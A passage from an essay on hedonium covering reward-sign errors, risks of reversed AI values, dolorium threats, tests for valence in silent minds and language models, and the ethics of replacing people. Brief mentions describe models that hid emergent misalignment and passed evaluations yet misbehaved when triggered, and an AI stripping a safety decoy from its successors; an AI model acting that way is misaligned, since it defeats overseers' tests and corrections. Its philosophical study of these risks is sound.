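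*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the values can change. A program cycles through three states and gets a reward of 3 once per cycle, which averages 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the three states have values of about 101, 99 and 100. Subtracting the average reward from the reward at each step lowers each value by 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100, so the values become about 1, −1 and 0, while the program goes round the same cycle as before.

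Naik and colleagues recommend subtracting the average reward because it helps programs learn. Adding a constant to every reward can make standard methods do much worse, so a shift can affect behaviour during learning. But this happens because small differences are hard to learn when they are added to a large number, which gives us no reason to think that the program feels any different.

Tomasik applies the argument to welfare in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). He finds it absurd that suffering could depend on whether a program's numbers have minus signs, since computers store a negative number as just another string of 0s and 1s. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who imagines making an injured robot's rewards positive. If the robot still yells for help, its pain has presumably not gone away.

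The derivation has an exception, because a program may be able to affect how long it runs. If it stops after *T* steps, the shift adds

*c*(1 − *γ*ᵀ) / (1 − *γ*)

which depends on *T*. If being switched off counts as zero, a program with only negative rewards should try to stop as soon as possible, and one with only positive rewards should try to keep going. That could help us locate the neutral point. But Tomasik doubts that it is what separates pleasure from pain, since he would still feel the difference if he knew exactly when he would die. He finds it more plausible that negative experiences are those an agent tries to get away from, though he admits that this is often unclear too. A program that balances a pole could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

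Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoid the problem by defining happiness as doing better than expected:

happiness = reward + *γ* × (value of the next state) − (value of the current state)

If we shift every reward and let the program relearn its values, the added constants cancel out. But hedonium does badly on this definition. A program that always receives a reward of *r* and knows it will continue assigns every state a value of *r* / (1 − *γ*), so its happiness is

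*r* + *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *r* / (1 − *γ*) = 0

However large the reward, the program is never happy, because nothing is ever better than expected. Daswani and Leike set aside whether such happiness is conscious and use "pleasure" for the reward itself. A hedonist could therefore say that the program has great pleasure without happiness, but would then need another way to find the zero point. The definition also has no clear empirical advantage over total reward, which predicted people's reported happiness about as well in data from a smartphone experiment. Daswani and Leike call their analysis inconclusive.

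A misplaced zero point is most dangerous for faint pleasures. Suppose a joule can produce either one pleasure of 1,000 units or a thousand pleasures of one unit each. A designer who cares only about the total would see no difference between the two. If the engineers have set the zero point two units too low, the intense pleasure is really worth 998 units, so the error hardly matters. But each faint pleasure is really a discomfort of one unit, and the total is −1,000.

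### Why almost right can be worse than completely wrong

In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses near misses, in which an AI almost shares human values. Such an AI might fill the universe with minds like ours but get some of the details wrong, whereas an AI that ignores human values and makes paperclips leaves a universe with few minds in it. If someone asks the near-miss AI for as many happy creatures as possible, and its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, it could create vast numbers of people with severe depression or anxiety.

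His real-life example is a fake security warning that hackers emailed in 2016 to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's computer staff whether it was real. One of them, Charles Delavan, called it legitimate and advised changing the password immediately. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm, but the nearly right one let the hackers into the account.

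Tomasik thinks a mind that is slightly wrong would usually suffer far less than one optimized for pain, because its suffering is a side effect. That suffering could still be terrible. The worst possible suffering may be far worse than anything humans experience, and a single digital mind could in principle suffer so severely, even in a short life, that it outweighed all other suffering in the world. Philosophers have called such a mind a "disutility monster", the reverse of Nozick's utility monster.

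Tomasik also isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that roughly understands human values might avoid causing the most extreme agony, while one that makes paperclips would be indifferent to suffering and might simulate people in unbearable pain if the simulations were useful for its work. A near-miss AI could also have a mistaken idea of sentience, and might then create very few minds that feel anything.

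The danger of a near miss in building hedonium depends on how many of the designs close to bliss are painful and how many feel nothing. Suppose a design has 1,000 settings, one of which determines whether the feeling is good or bad. If the engineers get one setting wrong at random, there is a 0.1% chance that they turn pleasure into pain. Any other error would produce something else, such as weaker pleasure or no feeling at all, so painful designs would be rare among near misses in this example.

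Evidence from brains is less reassuring, because damage to a pleasure system can leave a reaction unchanged, weaken it or reverse it. In the cases described earlier, losing the insula left a patient's feelings intact, damage to the subthalamic nucleus weakened rats' "liking" for sugar, and damage to the ventral pallidum turned it into disgust. Three examples are too few to show how common reversals are, and the rats may not have felt anything. If Berridge is right that the damage to the pallidum released an existing disgust response, an engineer writing a program from scratch could leave that response out.

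### Keeping the worst out of reach

Designers could also try to make sure that no small error leads to the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that maximizes an exact description of human values, *V*, fails this test because one changed sign would make it maximize −*V*. For disasters that would only kill everyone, Yudkowsky thinks trying to prevent such errors is probably the best we can do, because any powerful AI's design is close to many that would cause them. Far fewer designs would produce fates worse than death, so he thinks we can stay well away from those.

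Designers could add a decoy to guard against a sign flip, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect the simple version to work. They would tell the AI that the worst possible event is for a certain meaningless code to appear on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the AI's values, it would then cover the universe with paper bearing the code instead of torturing anyone. He thinks a clever AI would realize that the event matters only because of its own programming, and would remove the decoy from its successors. The decoy would also fail if the error reversed only the AI's other values.

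Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to avoid giving early AIs a complete description of human values, especially of what we would consider worse than death. That is harder for hedonium, because the builder needs to know how to produce extreme pleasure. If Moen is right that pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension, knowing how to produce extreme pleasure may also make it easy to work out how to produce extreme pain. If they use separate machinery, as Shriver argues, an engineer could leave out the machinery for pain, and a reversed signal might then produce nothing worse than an absence of pleasure.

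Tomasik mentions a similar possibility at the level of goals. If the goal of an AI that counted only happiness and ignored suffering were reversed, the AI would try to minimize happiness, which an empty universe would achieve. He suggests, half joking, that this may be the only good argument for valuing happiness alone. But when working correctly, such an AI would do nothing about suffering it caused by accident.

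### How unlikely must a reversal be?

Suppose a hedonium project has a probability *p* of producing equally optimized pain, and otherwise produces the intended pleasure. Let the pleasure be worth 1 and the pain −*w*, so that *w* combines how much pain the same resources would produce with how much more a unit of pain matters. The expected value is

(1 − *p*) − *pw*

which is positive only if

*p* < 1 / (1 + *w*)

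| Weight of pain (*w*) | Highest acceptable chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | about 9.1% |
| 100 | about 0.99% |

If the project might also produce matter that feels nothing, bliss must be more than *w* times as likely as reversal for the project to be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 90% chance of emptiness, a 9% chance of bliss and a 1% chance of agony. The project is then worthwhile if *w* is below 9, although it will probably achieve nothing. Leaving the matter alone counts as zero in this calculation. If people could use the matter for something good instead, the chance of reversal would have to be lower still.

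The threshold is much stricter for someone whose main goal is to prevent suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI that tried to minimize suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, but if its goal were reversed, it would create the maximum. Building it would be a mistake if the chance of reversal were more than one in a million. Someone who wants hedonium can accept a higher risk because so little pleasure exists now compared with what might be possible.

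### Agony as a threat

All of this assumes that nobody wants to make dolorium. Anyone who works out how to keep a mind in extreme pleasure has probably also learned a good deal about keeping one in extreme pain, unless the two depend on very different mechanisms. A published design for hedonium could therefore help a sadist or a blackmailer make dolorium.

Shulman asks whether threats of dolorium would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure, and the answer depends partly on *w*. Suppose a rival controls 1% of a galaxy and the hedonists control the rest. If *w* is 10, turning the rival's 1% into dolorium would be as bad for the hedonists as losing 10% of the galaxy's hedonium, so they should be willing to give up almost that much to prevent it. A promise to turn the same 1% into hedonium would be worth only 1% to them. The rival would also keep its resources if its threat succeeded,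 whereas keeping the promise would use them up.

Never giving in to threats would remove the incentive to make them, but only if rivals believed the policy. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI shares our values exactly but can be blackmailed, the most effective threat against it is whatever we would consider the worst possible outcome.

Hedonic Treader, who raised the possibility of such threats in a comment on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, also gave a reason to expect little hedonium or dolorium. If many groups compete to colonize space, those that spend their resources on reproducing will outgrow those that spend them on bliss. Dolorium would then have little use, because nobody powerful would care enough about suffering to give in to the threats. On this view, the amounts of hedonium and dolorium tend to rise and fall together, so a future with powerful hedonists has more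 of both. They can't treat the risk of dolorium as fixed when they decide how much hedonium to pursue.

People could also cause great suffering without wanting to, if they didn't care enough to prevent it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns about AI successfully aligned with current values, because those values often give little priority to preventing suffering. A company might keep running a profitable design even if it caused suffering.

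### Which precautions would help?

Tomasik suggests error-correcting memory to guard against stray cosmic rays, and sanity checks and independent teams to guard against human slips. Suppose two teams each have a 1% chance of reversing the sign, and the system runs only if they agree. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both reverse it is 1 in 10,000. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that both rely on the same wrong theory of which states feel good. The total risk is then about 1.1 in 1,000, and adding more teams hardly reduces it, because they may rely on that theory too.

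Ziegler and colleagues suggest an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop the production line when they see a fault. With one, any of the people rating GPT-2's output could have stopped the run while the researchers slept. This safeguard works only if somebody can see the fault, and a system that passes its tests may still have one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes attempts to fix emergent misalignment that only hid it. The models passed standard evaluations but still misbehaved when something in the context triggered the misalignment.

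If a test for suffering works, building gradually limits the damage. An engineer could run one program for a second, then a thousand programs for an hour, and fill a planet much later. Suppose a new design has a 20% chance of being reversed, so that it produces suffering instead of bliss, and a trial catches 99% of reversed designs without rejecting any good ones. A design that passes then has about a 0.25% chance of being reversed, and its expected pleasure outweighs its expected pain even if pain counts 100 times as much. If the trial can't tell silent bliss from silent agony, the chance stays at 20%, and the expected pain outweighs the expected pleasure even if pain counts only ten times as much.

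## How could anyone check that a silent mind feels good?

A trial run catches a reversed design only if somebody can tell how the program feels. We judge how other people feel by what they say, what they choose and how they look. Researchers studying rats can still observe their choices and facial reactions to taste. A stripped-down hedonium program would provide none of this evidence. A test would have to work on a mind that does nothing, and show both that it feels something and that the feeling is good.

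### Looking for pleasure in brain scans

One approach is to find a marker of pleasure, a measurable pattern of brain activity that occurs when people feel good and not otherwise. Researchers have to calibrate the marker on people who can say how they feel. In *Neural correlates of up-regulating positive emotions in fMRI*, for example, people in a scanner rated their feelings from trial to trial as they looked at pictures, and the researchers searched for brain activity that rose and fell with the ratings.

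A brain region that was active only during pleasant feelings would be an obvious marker of them. In *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (2016), Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues looked for one by pooling 397 brain-imaging studies with a total of 6,827 participants. They found no region that responded only to positive feelings or only to negative ones. Areas such as the amygdala and the front of the insula responded to both, though on the left side they responded more often to negative feelings. Activity in one area near the front of the brain partly fit the idea of a single scale from bad to good. But the data didn't show whether its activity fell during unpleasant feelings, so Lindquist and colleagues call it only a candidate.

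They also tested whether the overall pattern of activity could reveal valence when no single region did. They trained a computer program on results from 160 comparisons, half between positive and neutral conditions and half between negative and neutral ones, then tested it on 40 new comparisons. Over 100 repetitions, it classified 52% correctly, no better than guessing.

Brain activity could still contain information about valence. Lindquist and colleagues had only the locations of the strongest activity reported in each study, and they expanded each location into a sphere about a centimetre in radius, so they couldn't have seen any finer pattern. In monkeys, some amygdala neurons respond more to juice and others more to an unpleasant puff of air. The connections between regions may also matter. *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization* links people's positive and negative feelings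 to several of the same regions, but to none of the same connections.

A finer marker could still mislead, because the same activity can have opposite effects in different circumstances. Lindquist and colleagues cite an experiment in which disrupting a chemical signal at one place in the nucleus accumbens made rats seek rewards in a safe environment but react defensively in a threatening one. A marker calibrated only on the safe rats would have given the wrong answer for the frightened ones. A marker calibrated on human brains could likewise be wrong about hedonium, which differs from a human brain far more than a frightened rat differs from a calm one.

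### Patients who cannot respond

Doctors already have to work out the mental states of patients who can't describe them. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who, five months after a severe head injury, was still in a vegetative state, awake but showing no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned her brain while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity changed with each instruction much as it did in healthy volunteers.

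*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests at six centres. Of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in a brain scan or in their brain's electrical activity. Of 112 patients who did visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) showed such a response, so the tests missed most of the patients known to be able to follow commands.

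If the test were equally sensitive in both groups, about 65% of the silent patients could follow commands (25% divided by 38%). That assumption may well be wrong, but the calculation shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes an earlier study in which three patients failed such a test. One later recovered enough to say she had understood the task and tried to do it.

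A positive result is good evidence of awareness but almost no evidence about valence. Someone who imagines tennis on request could be content, bored or in agony. Some patients can use mental imagery to answer yes-or-no questions, so a doctor could ask whether they are in pain, but then the evidence is a report again. A hedonium program, with no language or memory, couldn't take the test.

Hawkins, who practises palliative care for people with brain injuries, thinks doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and strongly consider treating them for pain. This is sensible because ignoring a suffering patient is much worse than giving unnecessary painkillers. The same caution would count against building hedonium, because it gives us reason to worry that a silent program might be suffering without supporting the belief that it is happy.

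### Brain tissue with no input or output

Patients who follow commands can at least hear, so a closer comparison for hedonium is living brain tissue that receives no sensory input and controls no muscles. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini call such tissue an "island of awareness" if it is conscious. Their candidates include organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), brains kept active outside the body, and cerebral hemispheres that surgeons have disconnected from the rest of the brain to treat severe epilepsy.

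Massimini helped develop a test of consciousness that doesn't require the patient to respond. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical activity that follows. In people who are awake or dreaming, this activity is complex and differs across the cortex. In deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, it is much simpler. In principle, researchers could apply the same idea to an isolated hemisphere, or even to a program.

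Recordings from children who had the surgery show that the isolated hemisphere produced slow waves like those of deep sleep even while the child was awake, which suggests that it probably isn't conscious. But scientists learned what slow waves mean from people with whole brains, who can wake up and say whether they were dreaming, and an isolated hemisphere can't give such a report.

The echo test also measures consciousness but not pleasure, since terror and delight can both produce a complex echo. And it might wrongly reject hedonium, because a program that repeats one state could produce a very simple echo whether or not it feels anything.

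### Is pleasure a kind of symmetry?

A theory that tied valence to the structure of an experience could in principle be applied to any mind, including a silent one. The best-known attempt is the symmetry theory of valence, which Michael Johnson, a co-founder of the Qualia Research Institute, proposed in 2016. Johnson assumes that for every experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and he proposes that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. An object is symmetrical if some transformation leaves it the same, as a snowflake is when rotated by 60 degrees.

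Neuroscientists have found valence very messy, but Johnson thinks this is because they study it in brains, which are messy. Valence itself might be simple, just as the laws of electromagnetism are simple even though a radio is complicated. Others reply that "pleasure" may be like "life", a useful word for a loose collection of processes that no exact formula describes.

Johnson suggested several tests. Pleasant brain states should be more compressible than unpleasant ones, meaning that a computer could describe them in fewer bits. Stimulating the brain or the vagus nerve in a harmonious pattern should feel better than using a similar but discordant one. His colleague Andrés Gómez Emilsson later proposed breaking a person's brain activity down into the waves at which their brain naturally resonates, calculating how harmonious the combination is, and comparing the result with the person's ratings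 of how they feel.

The theory has little direct evidence so far. Even if harmonious brain waves were found to accompany good moods, they would be another marker calibrated on human reports. The symmetry of a brain wave also isn't the symmetry of an experience. Nobody knows how to derive Johnson's mathematical object from a brain, let alone from a computer program. Until somebody does, two researchers could make different assumptions about the object and reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

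### What if there is nothing hidden to find?

All these methods seem to leave a gap between what researchers can measure and what the mind feels. Illusionists about consciousness think the gap is an illusion. They accept that it hurts to burn your finger, but deny that the pain has a private, indescribable quality beyond what your brain is doing. On this view, the pain is the brain state itself, not something the brain state produces.

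A recent proposal for a project to build hedonium relies on this view. If pleasure just is a certain functional organization, anyone who builds that organization has built pleasure, and there is nothing further to check. The proposal compares people who doubt this to a nineteenth-century biologist who learns how organisms grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and then asks which of these processes generates life. The biologist is looking for a vital force that doesn't exist. The proposal recommends that researchers stop asking what generates pleasure and study what happens in people's brains when they judge that they feel good, including what their brains represent and what they become disposed to do. Researchers should then build a simple system that does the same.

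If illusionism is true and we know which organization counts as pleasure, we can check hedonium for bliss by inspecting the program. Even if the program is silent, its programmer can read every line of code and every number in memory.

The second condition is very demanding, and the person who made the proposal admits several gaps. Neuroscience is far from explaining pleasure in this detail, and it might be better to wait for more powerful AI tools. Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding it either. In 2016 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor that engineers already understood, and the methods didn't reveal how it processed information.

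Deciding which parts of the organization matter morally is harder. People in pain are disposed to swear, but an animal that can't swear may suffer just as much. An illusionist can't just pick the parts that produce the private feeling, so they have to explain in physical terms what makes pleasure good. The proposer has doubts about whether anyone can do that, and thinks illusionism is only about 60% likely to be true.

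The method also starts from people's judgments about their own feelings. If those judgments are part of what pleasure is, a program that can't make judgments can't feel pleasure, and hedonium would need at least a simple ability to represent its own states. If they aren't, illusionists still have to say how many of pleasure's other parts a program needs. There may be no exact answer, just as there may be none to whether a virus is alive.

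### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models are the closest practice case researchers have. They can produce text, unlike hedonium, and researchers can record and alter everything inside them.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the model's internal activity across those stories, and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The result was a "vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the emotion.

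They then gave the model pairs of activities and recorded which it chose. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. On the usual version of that scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% of them. Strengthening the "hostile" vector lowered scores by an average of 303 points.

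Turning a language model's "blissful" vector up as far as it will go wouldn't necessarily make the model hedonium. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found that the model uses the same vectors for its own side of a conversation, for the user's side and for characters in a story. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that a pleasure has to belong to whoever is having it. An actor keeps track of a character's pain without being in pain, and a strong "blissful" vector might only mean that the model is processing the idea of somebody's bliss.

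The consistency of the vectors is another reason for caution. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that Claude represents each emotion consistently, whereas the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies from one occasion to the next. This makes the vectors easier to read than a brain scan, but less like the human emotions they are named after.

Williams also assesses two other studies. In one, from the Center for AI Safety, Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the models had taken part in them, and asked which conversation had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent, especially in larger models. When the researchers let models end a conversation, the models tended to end the kind they rated as less happy, though this tendency was much weaker in some models. Williams suggests a simpler explanation. Training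 teaches models that some topics are inappropriate, which could make them rate conversations about those topics badly and end them.

In the other study, Han and colleagues used rewards and penalties to train a small model to navigate a maze, and identified an internal direction that distinguished success from failure. Pushing the model along this direction towards failure made it doubt its answers and refuse more requests, even on unrelated tasks. The researchers interpret the direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. But as Williams notes, a calm chess player can know that the game is going badly without feeling bad.

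Williams concludes that these studies have found systematic internal states that affect behaviour, but haven't shown that the states play the role of pleasure or pain. For instance, no one tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state, as a person with a headache does by taking a painkiller. That would be a good experiment, but it would only work on a mind that can act.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told models to win points in a game, and said that some options came with pain or pleasure of a stated intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models gave up points in at least one version of the game once the stated intensity was high enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was. These models are now old, and the pain existed only as a description in the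 prompt. A model can learn from human writing that people make sacrifices to avoid severe pain, so we'd expect the same results from a good imitation of human choices.

### Why a model's word is weak evidence

A language model learns from text in which people describe their feelings, so it could describe bliss fluently whether or not it felt any. Its developers can also train it on how to answer questions about itself. Because they could train one copy to say that it is blissful and another to say that it feels nothing, such a report is mostly evidence of how the model was trained.

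The problem also affects any marker that researchers calibrate on the reports. Ren and colleagues trained a simple program to predict models' stated preferences from their internal activity, and it was right 82.9% of the time. The activity therefore contains information about what the models will say, but a marker based on it can't be more trustworthy than the reports themselves. We could call such a pattern in a person a marker of happiness because we already trust people's reports of happiness.

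Some of a model's reports about itself do depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they weren't inferring it from their own output. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), told models that half the trials would contain no inserted thought, which makes "yes" a less obvious answer.

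Such a report is better evidence than one that a model has learned to recite. But it shows only that the model can detect the state, and a thermostat can detect heat without feeling hot. Lindsey also warns that models often add details that nobody can verify, such as that an inserted thought felt "overly intense", and we would need details of that kind to tell whether a mind feels good.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes stricter standards for attributing good or bad states to a model, while leaving open whether the model feels them. Several measures of a state should agree, and the state should predict what the model does outside the setting that produced it. The paper cites one candidate, a "pain direction" in 25 models that responds when somebody tries to harm the model or keeps rejecting its work. These standards are sensible for a chatbot, but hedonium couldn't meet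 them because it does nothing that a measure of its welfare could predict.

People could agree on every measurement of a mind and still disagree about whether it feels pleasure, because they accept different accounts of what pleasure is. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), AI agents built on language models probably don't have pleasure if it is a distinctive kind of feeling, but they may have it if it consists in having the right attitude to something.

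### Removing one faculty at a time

A more careful plan is to start with a mind that can report bliss and strip it down gradually, checking at each step that the marker of its pleasure is still there. Suppose engineers have an emulation of a woman called Nadia, and we are satisfied that it is conscious. They find a pattern in its activity that is present whenever Nadia says she is in bliss and almost never otherwise. They take this pattern as the marker and begin removing other parts of the emulation.

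| What the engineers have removed so far | How they can check that Nadia still feels bliss |
|---|---|
| Speech | She presses a button |
| Speech and movement | She imagines tennis for "yes" and her home for "no" |
| All of these and language | They restore her language the next day and ask what she remembers |
| All of these and the ability to form memories | They can look only at the marker |
| All of these, perception and any sense of self | They can look only at the marker |

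The first few steps are fairly safe. Losing your voice doesn't end your happiness, and Nadia can confirm this for herself. In a real case, the patient who failed the scan later filled in her silent period by reporting that she had been trying.

The checks stop working when the engineers remove memory as well as language. A person with amnesia can say how she feels now, as the patients who watched sad and funny films did, and a person who temporarily loses language can describe the experience afterwards. A mind that has lost both can't report a feeling at the time, and it can't report it later even if its language and memory are restored, because it never stored the experience.

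From this point on, the marker may persist after the feeling has gone. Similarly, the "on air" light outside a radio studio reliably shows that the microphone is live until somebody disconnects the microphone and leaves the light wired up. Anyone who then trusts the light because it has been accurate for years will be mistaken.

We can work out how much an unchanged marker should reassure the engineers. Let *p* be the chance, before they look, that the feeling survived the latest removal. Suppose that the marker is always present if it did survive, and is present with probability *q* if it didn't. If the engineers see the marker, the chance that the feeling is still there becomes

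*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose *p* is 50%. Seeing the marker raises the chance to about 99% if *q* is 1%, but leaves it at 50% if *q* is 100%. While Nadia could talk, the engineers could estimate *q* by counting how often the marker appeared when she said she felt no bliss. Once she can't report, they can't measure it, and the old estimate may no longer apply.

Small risks also accumulate. If each of ten removals has an independent 10% chance of ending the feeling without affecting the marker, the feeling has only about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, even though every check will find the marker intact.

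Reconnecting Nadia's speech at the end and asking her would not settle whether the silent version felt good. The engineers would be questioning a different mind, one that includes the machinery needed to notice and describe a state. According to some theories, a state becomes conscious only when many parts of the mind can use it, or when the mind represents itself as being in that state. If one of these theories is true, reconnecting the machinery could create the bliss that Nadia reports. Her answer would then be sincere and correct, but it would not be evidence about the silent version.

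David Chalmers's well-known argument about gradually replacing neurons doesn't support gradually removing parts of a mind, because it depends on keeping the mind's functions the same. He imagines replacing a person's neurons with chips one by one. Since each chip does the same job as the neuron it replaces, the person goes on saying that everything feels normal, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own fading experiences. The engineers, however, are removing functions, including the one that would let Nadia notice if her bliss began to fade.

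The mind could also be in distress, which would be worse than feeling nothing. In rats, the same disruption had opposite effects in safe and threatening surroundings. Similarly, Nadia's marker may have accompanied pleasure only because of something the engineers later removed. Without it, the same pattern could accompany distress, and the engineers would see nothing unusual on their screens.

The engineers could stop at the last version they can still question, or give hedonium enough memory and language to report occasionally. The extra machinery would use computation in every copy. Adding it to only one copy in a thousand would avoid most of that computation, but the engineers could then question only those copies, not the silent ones.

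## Should such minds replace people or receive a share of resources?

If engineers overcame these difficulties and could build minds that reliably felt bliss, those minds would still need matter and energy that people could use. Total utilitarianism seems to imply that the minds should get all of it, even if everyone now alive has to die.

### Killing everyone to make something happier

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which somebody can kill every human, or every sentient being on Earth, and replace them with new beings, such as brains in vats or sentient machines. This would increase total future welfare, perhaps only slightly, so total utilitarianism implies that it would be right. It implies the same in a second case, Suboptimal Paradise, where the victims live without any suffering. In both cases people die for the sake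 of beings who don't exist yet, whereas Nozick's utility monster already exists when others make sacrifices for it.

Like Pearce, Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism against Ord's objection that it would require destroying the world. He argues that traditional utilitarians have a problem at least as serious, because killing to create more pleasure seems much harder to excuse than killing to prevent something worse. For example, a police officer can be excused for shooting someone who is about to commit murder.

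Utilitarians could reply that replacement isn't so terrible. Tännsjö imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot, and thinks we should step down if wiser and happier beings can take our place. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never written in favour of killing everyone to achieve this, and he may have a peaceful, gradual change in mind.

Another reply is that killing everyone would almost never have the best results in practice. The attempt could fail or cause vast suffering, and utilitarians usually achieve more by cooperating with other people. It might therefore be best for everyone to be firmly disposed against killing. Knutsson answers that if killing everyone did have the best results, it would still be right according to the theory. The best disposition for a dictator who controlled the whole future might also differ from the best one for everybody else.

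richard_ngo (2019), in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, brought Suboptimal Earth to the EA Forum, where some readers accepted replacement. One reason was that nobody's identity really lasts over time. If so, you will be gone in a moment whatever happens, and the only choice is whether your successor is someone like you or someone happier. Readers also discussed a civilization of utilitarians who volunteer to make way for happier beings. One of them found this much less repugnant, which suggests that a good deal of the horror comes from killing people against their will.

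Shulman, who doesn't call himself a utilitarian, rejected replacement in the same discussion. His main objection was contractarian, based on rules that people with different aims could all agree to, but he also cited common sense and pluralism about values. He thought these objections greatly outweighed the utilitarian case for replacement, and called it monomaniacal and overconfident to refuse existing beings even one galaxy out of billions. He also thought utilitarians would benefit from committing in advance to spare everyone, because others could then safely cooperate with them.

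Knutsson asked about a dictator who has made no such commitment and can safely ignore everyone else. Shulman suggested that even this dictator might have practical reasons for restraint, such as the possibility of being in a simulation run to see how dictators behave. If those reasons fail, he said, other people should keep anyone with such views from gaining that much power. That is sensible advice for everyone else, but a pure utilitarian would still have to say that the dictator acted rightly.

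### Leaving people a galaxy

Several writers have proposed compromises like Bostrom's suggestion that people keep the Milky Way. Pearce would start the utilitronium shockwave outside the territory of a future civilization. Its inhabitants would experience gradients of bliss on an island, or an archipelago, in a universe of utilitronium. He calls this theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective, for the same reason he expects people to shrug about the rock on the Moon. He thinks the islanders could also look after the universe, which hedonium couldn't do.

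Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

- **A:** humans get 100%.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries get 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, giving these minds 99.99% of resources and people 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, the same split may be over 90% as good as giving people everything, because advanced technology would make even a tiny share enormous by present standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that we could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a 0.01% share would give people two million.

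In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström compares Bostrom's similar use of fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. The comparison is a good objection to a total utilitarian who already controls everything, since leaving two million galaxies to people would mean giving up an astronomical amount of pleasure.

These fractions matter more when nobody knows whether A or B will be chosen. If the two are equally likely, a total utilitarian can expect about half the value of B and an ordinary person about half the value of A, so both should prefer to settle on C. If the alternative to B is worth almost nothing to the total utilitarian, they should prefer a guarantee of C to any gamble with less than a 99.99% chance of B.

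But whoever ends up with power may want to break the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom think that keeping a compromise stable is harder than describing one, and suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the human share. They point out that we already protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family.

Hedonium would be easier for humans to live alongside than most super-beneficiaries. Digital people who copied themselves could outvote humans or use up a basic income meant for everyone, but a program that only feels bliss doesn't vote or spend money. For the same reason, it couldn't defend its own share of resources, so it would depend on others to keep the agreement to share.

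### When a tiny share is enough

The compromise works because the two sides value extra resources differently. On a linear view, doubling the resources can double the value, however much there is already. On a bounded view, value can't exceed some limit, so extra resources eventually add almost no value.

Suppose Hana is a hedonist with a linear view and Paul is a pluralist with a bounded one. They have to divide 10,000 units of resources. Hana wants hedonium, and counts any pleasure in Paul's civilization as negligible by comparison. Paul wants a flourishing civilization and doesn't mind hedonium elsewhere. If Paul gets *y* units, let the value of the result, as a share of the best possible, be

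Hana's value = (10,000 − *y*) / 10,000

Paul's value = *y* / (*y* + 0.1)

| Units for hedonium | Units for the civilization | Hana's value | Paul's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9,999 | 1 | 99.99% | 90.9% |
| 9,990 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0% | almost 100% |

If Hana and Paul fought over the whole stock with even chances of winning, each could expect about half the value of having all of it. Hana should therefore accept any deal that gives her more than 5,000 units, and Paul any deal that gives him more than about a tenth of a unit. Almost any split between those limits leaves both better off than fighting.

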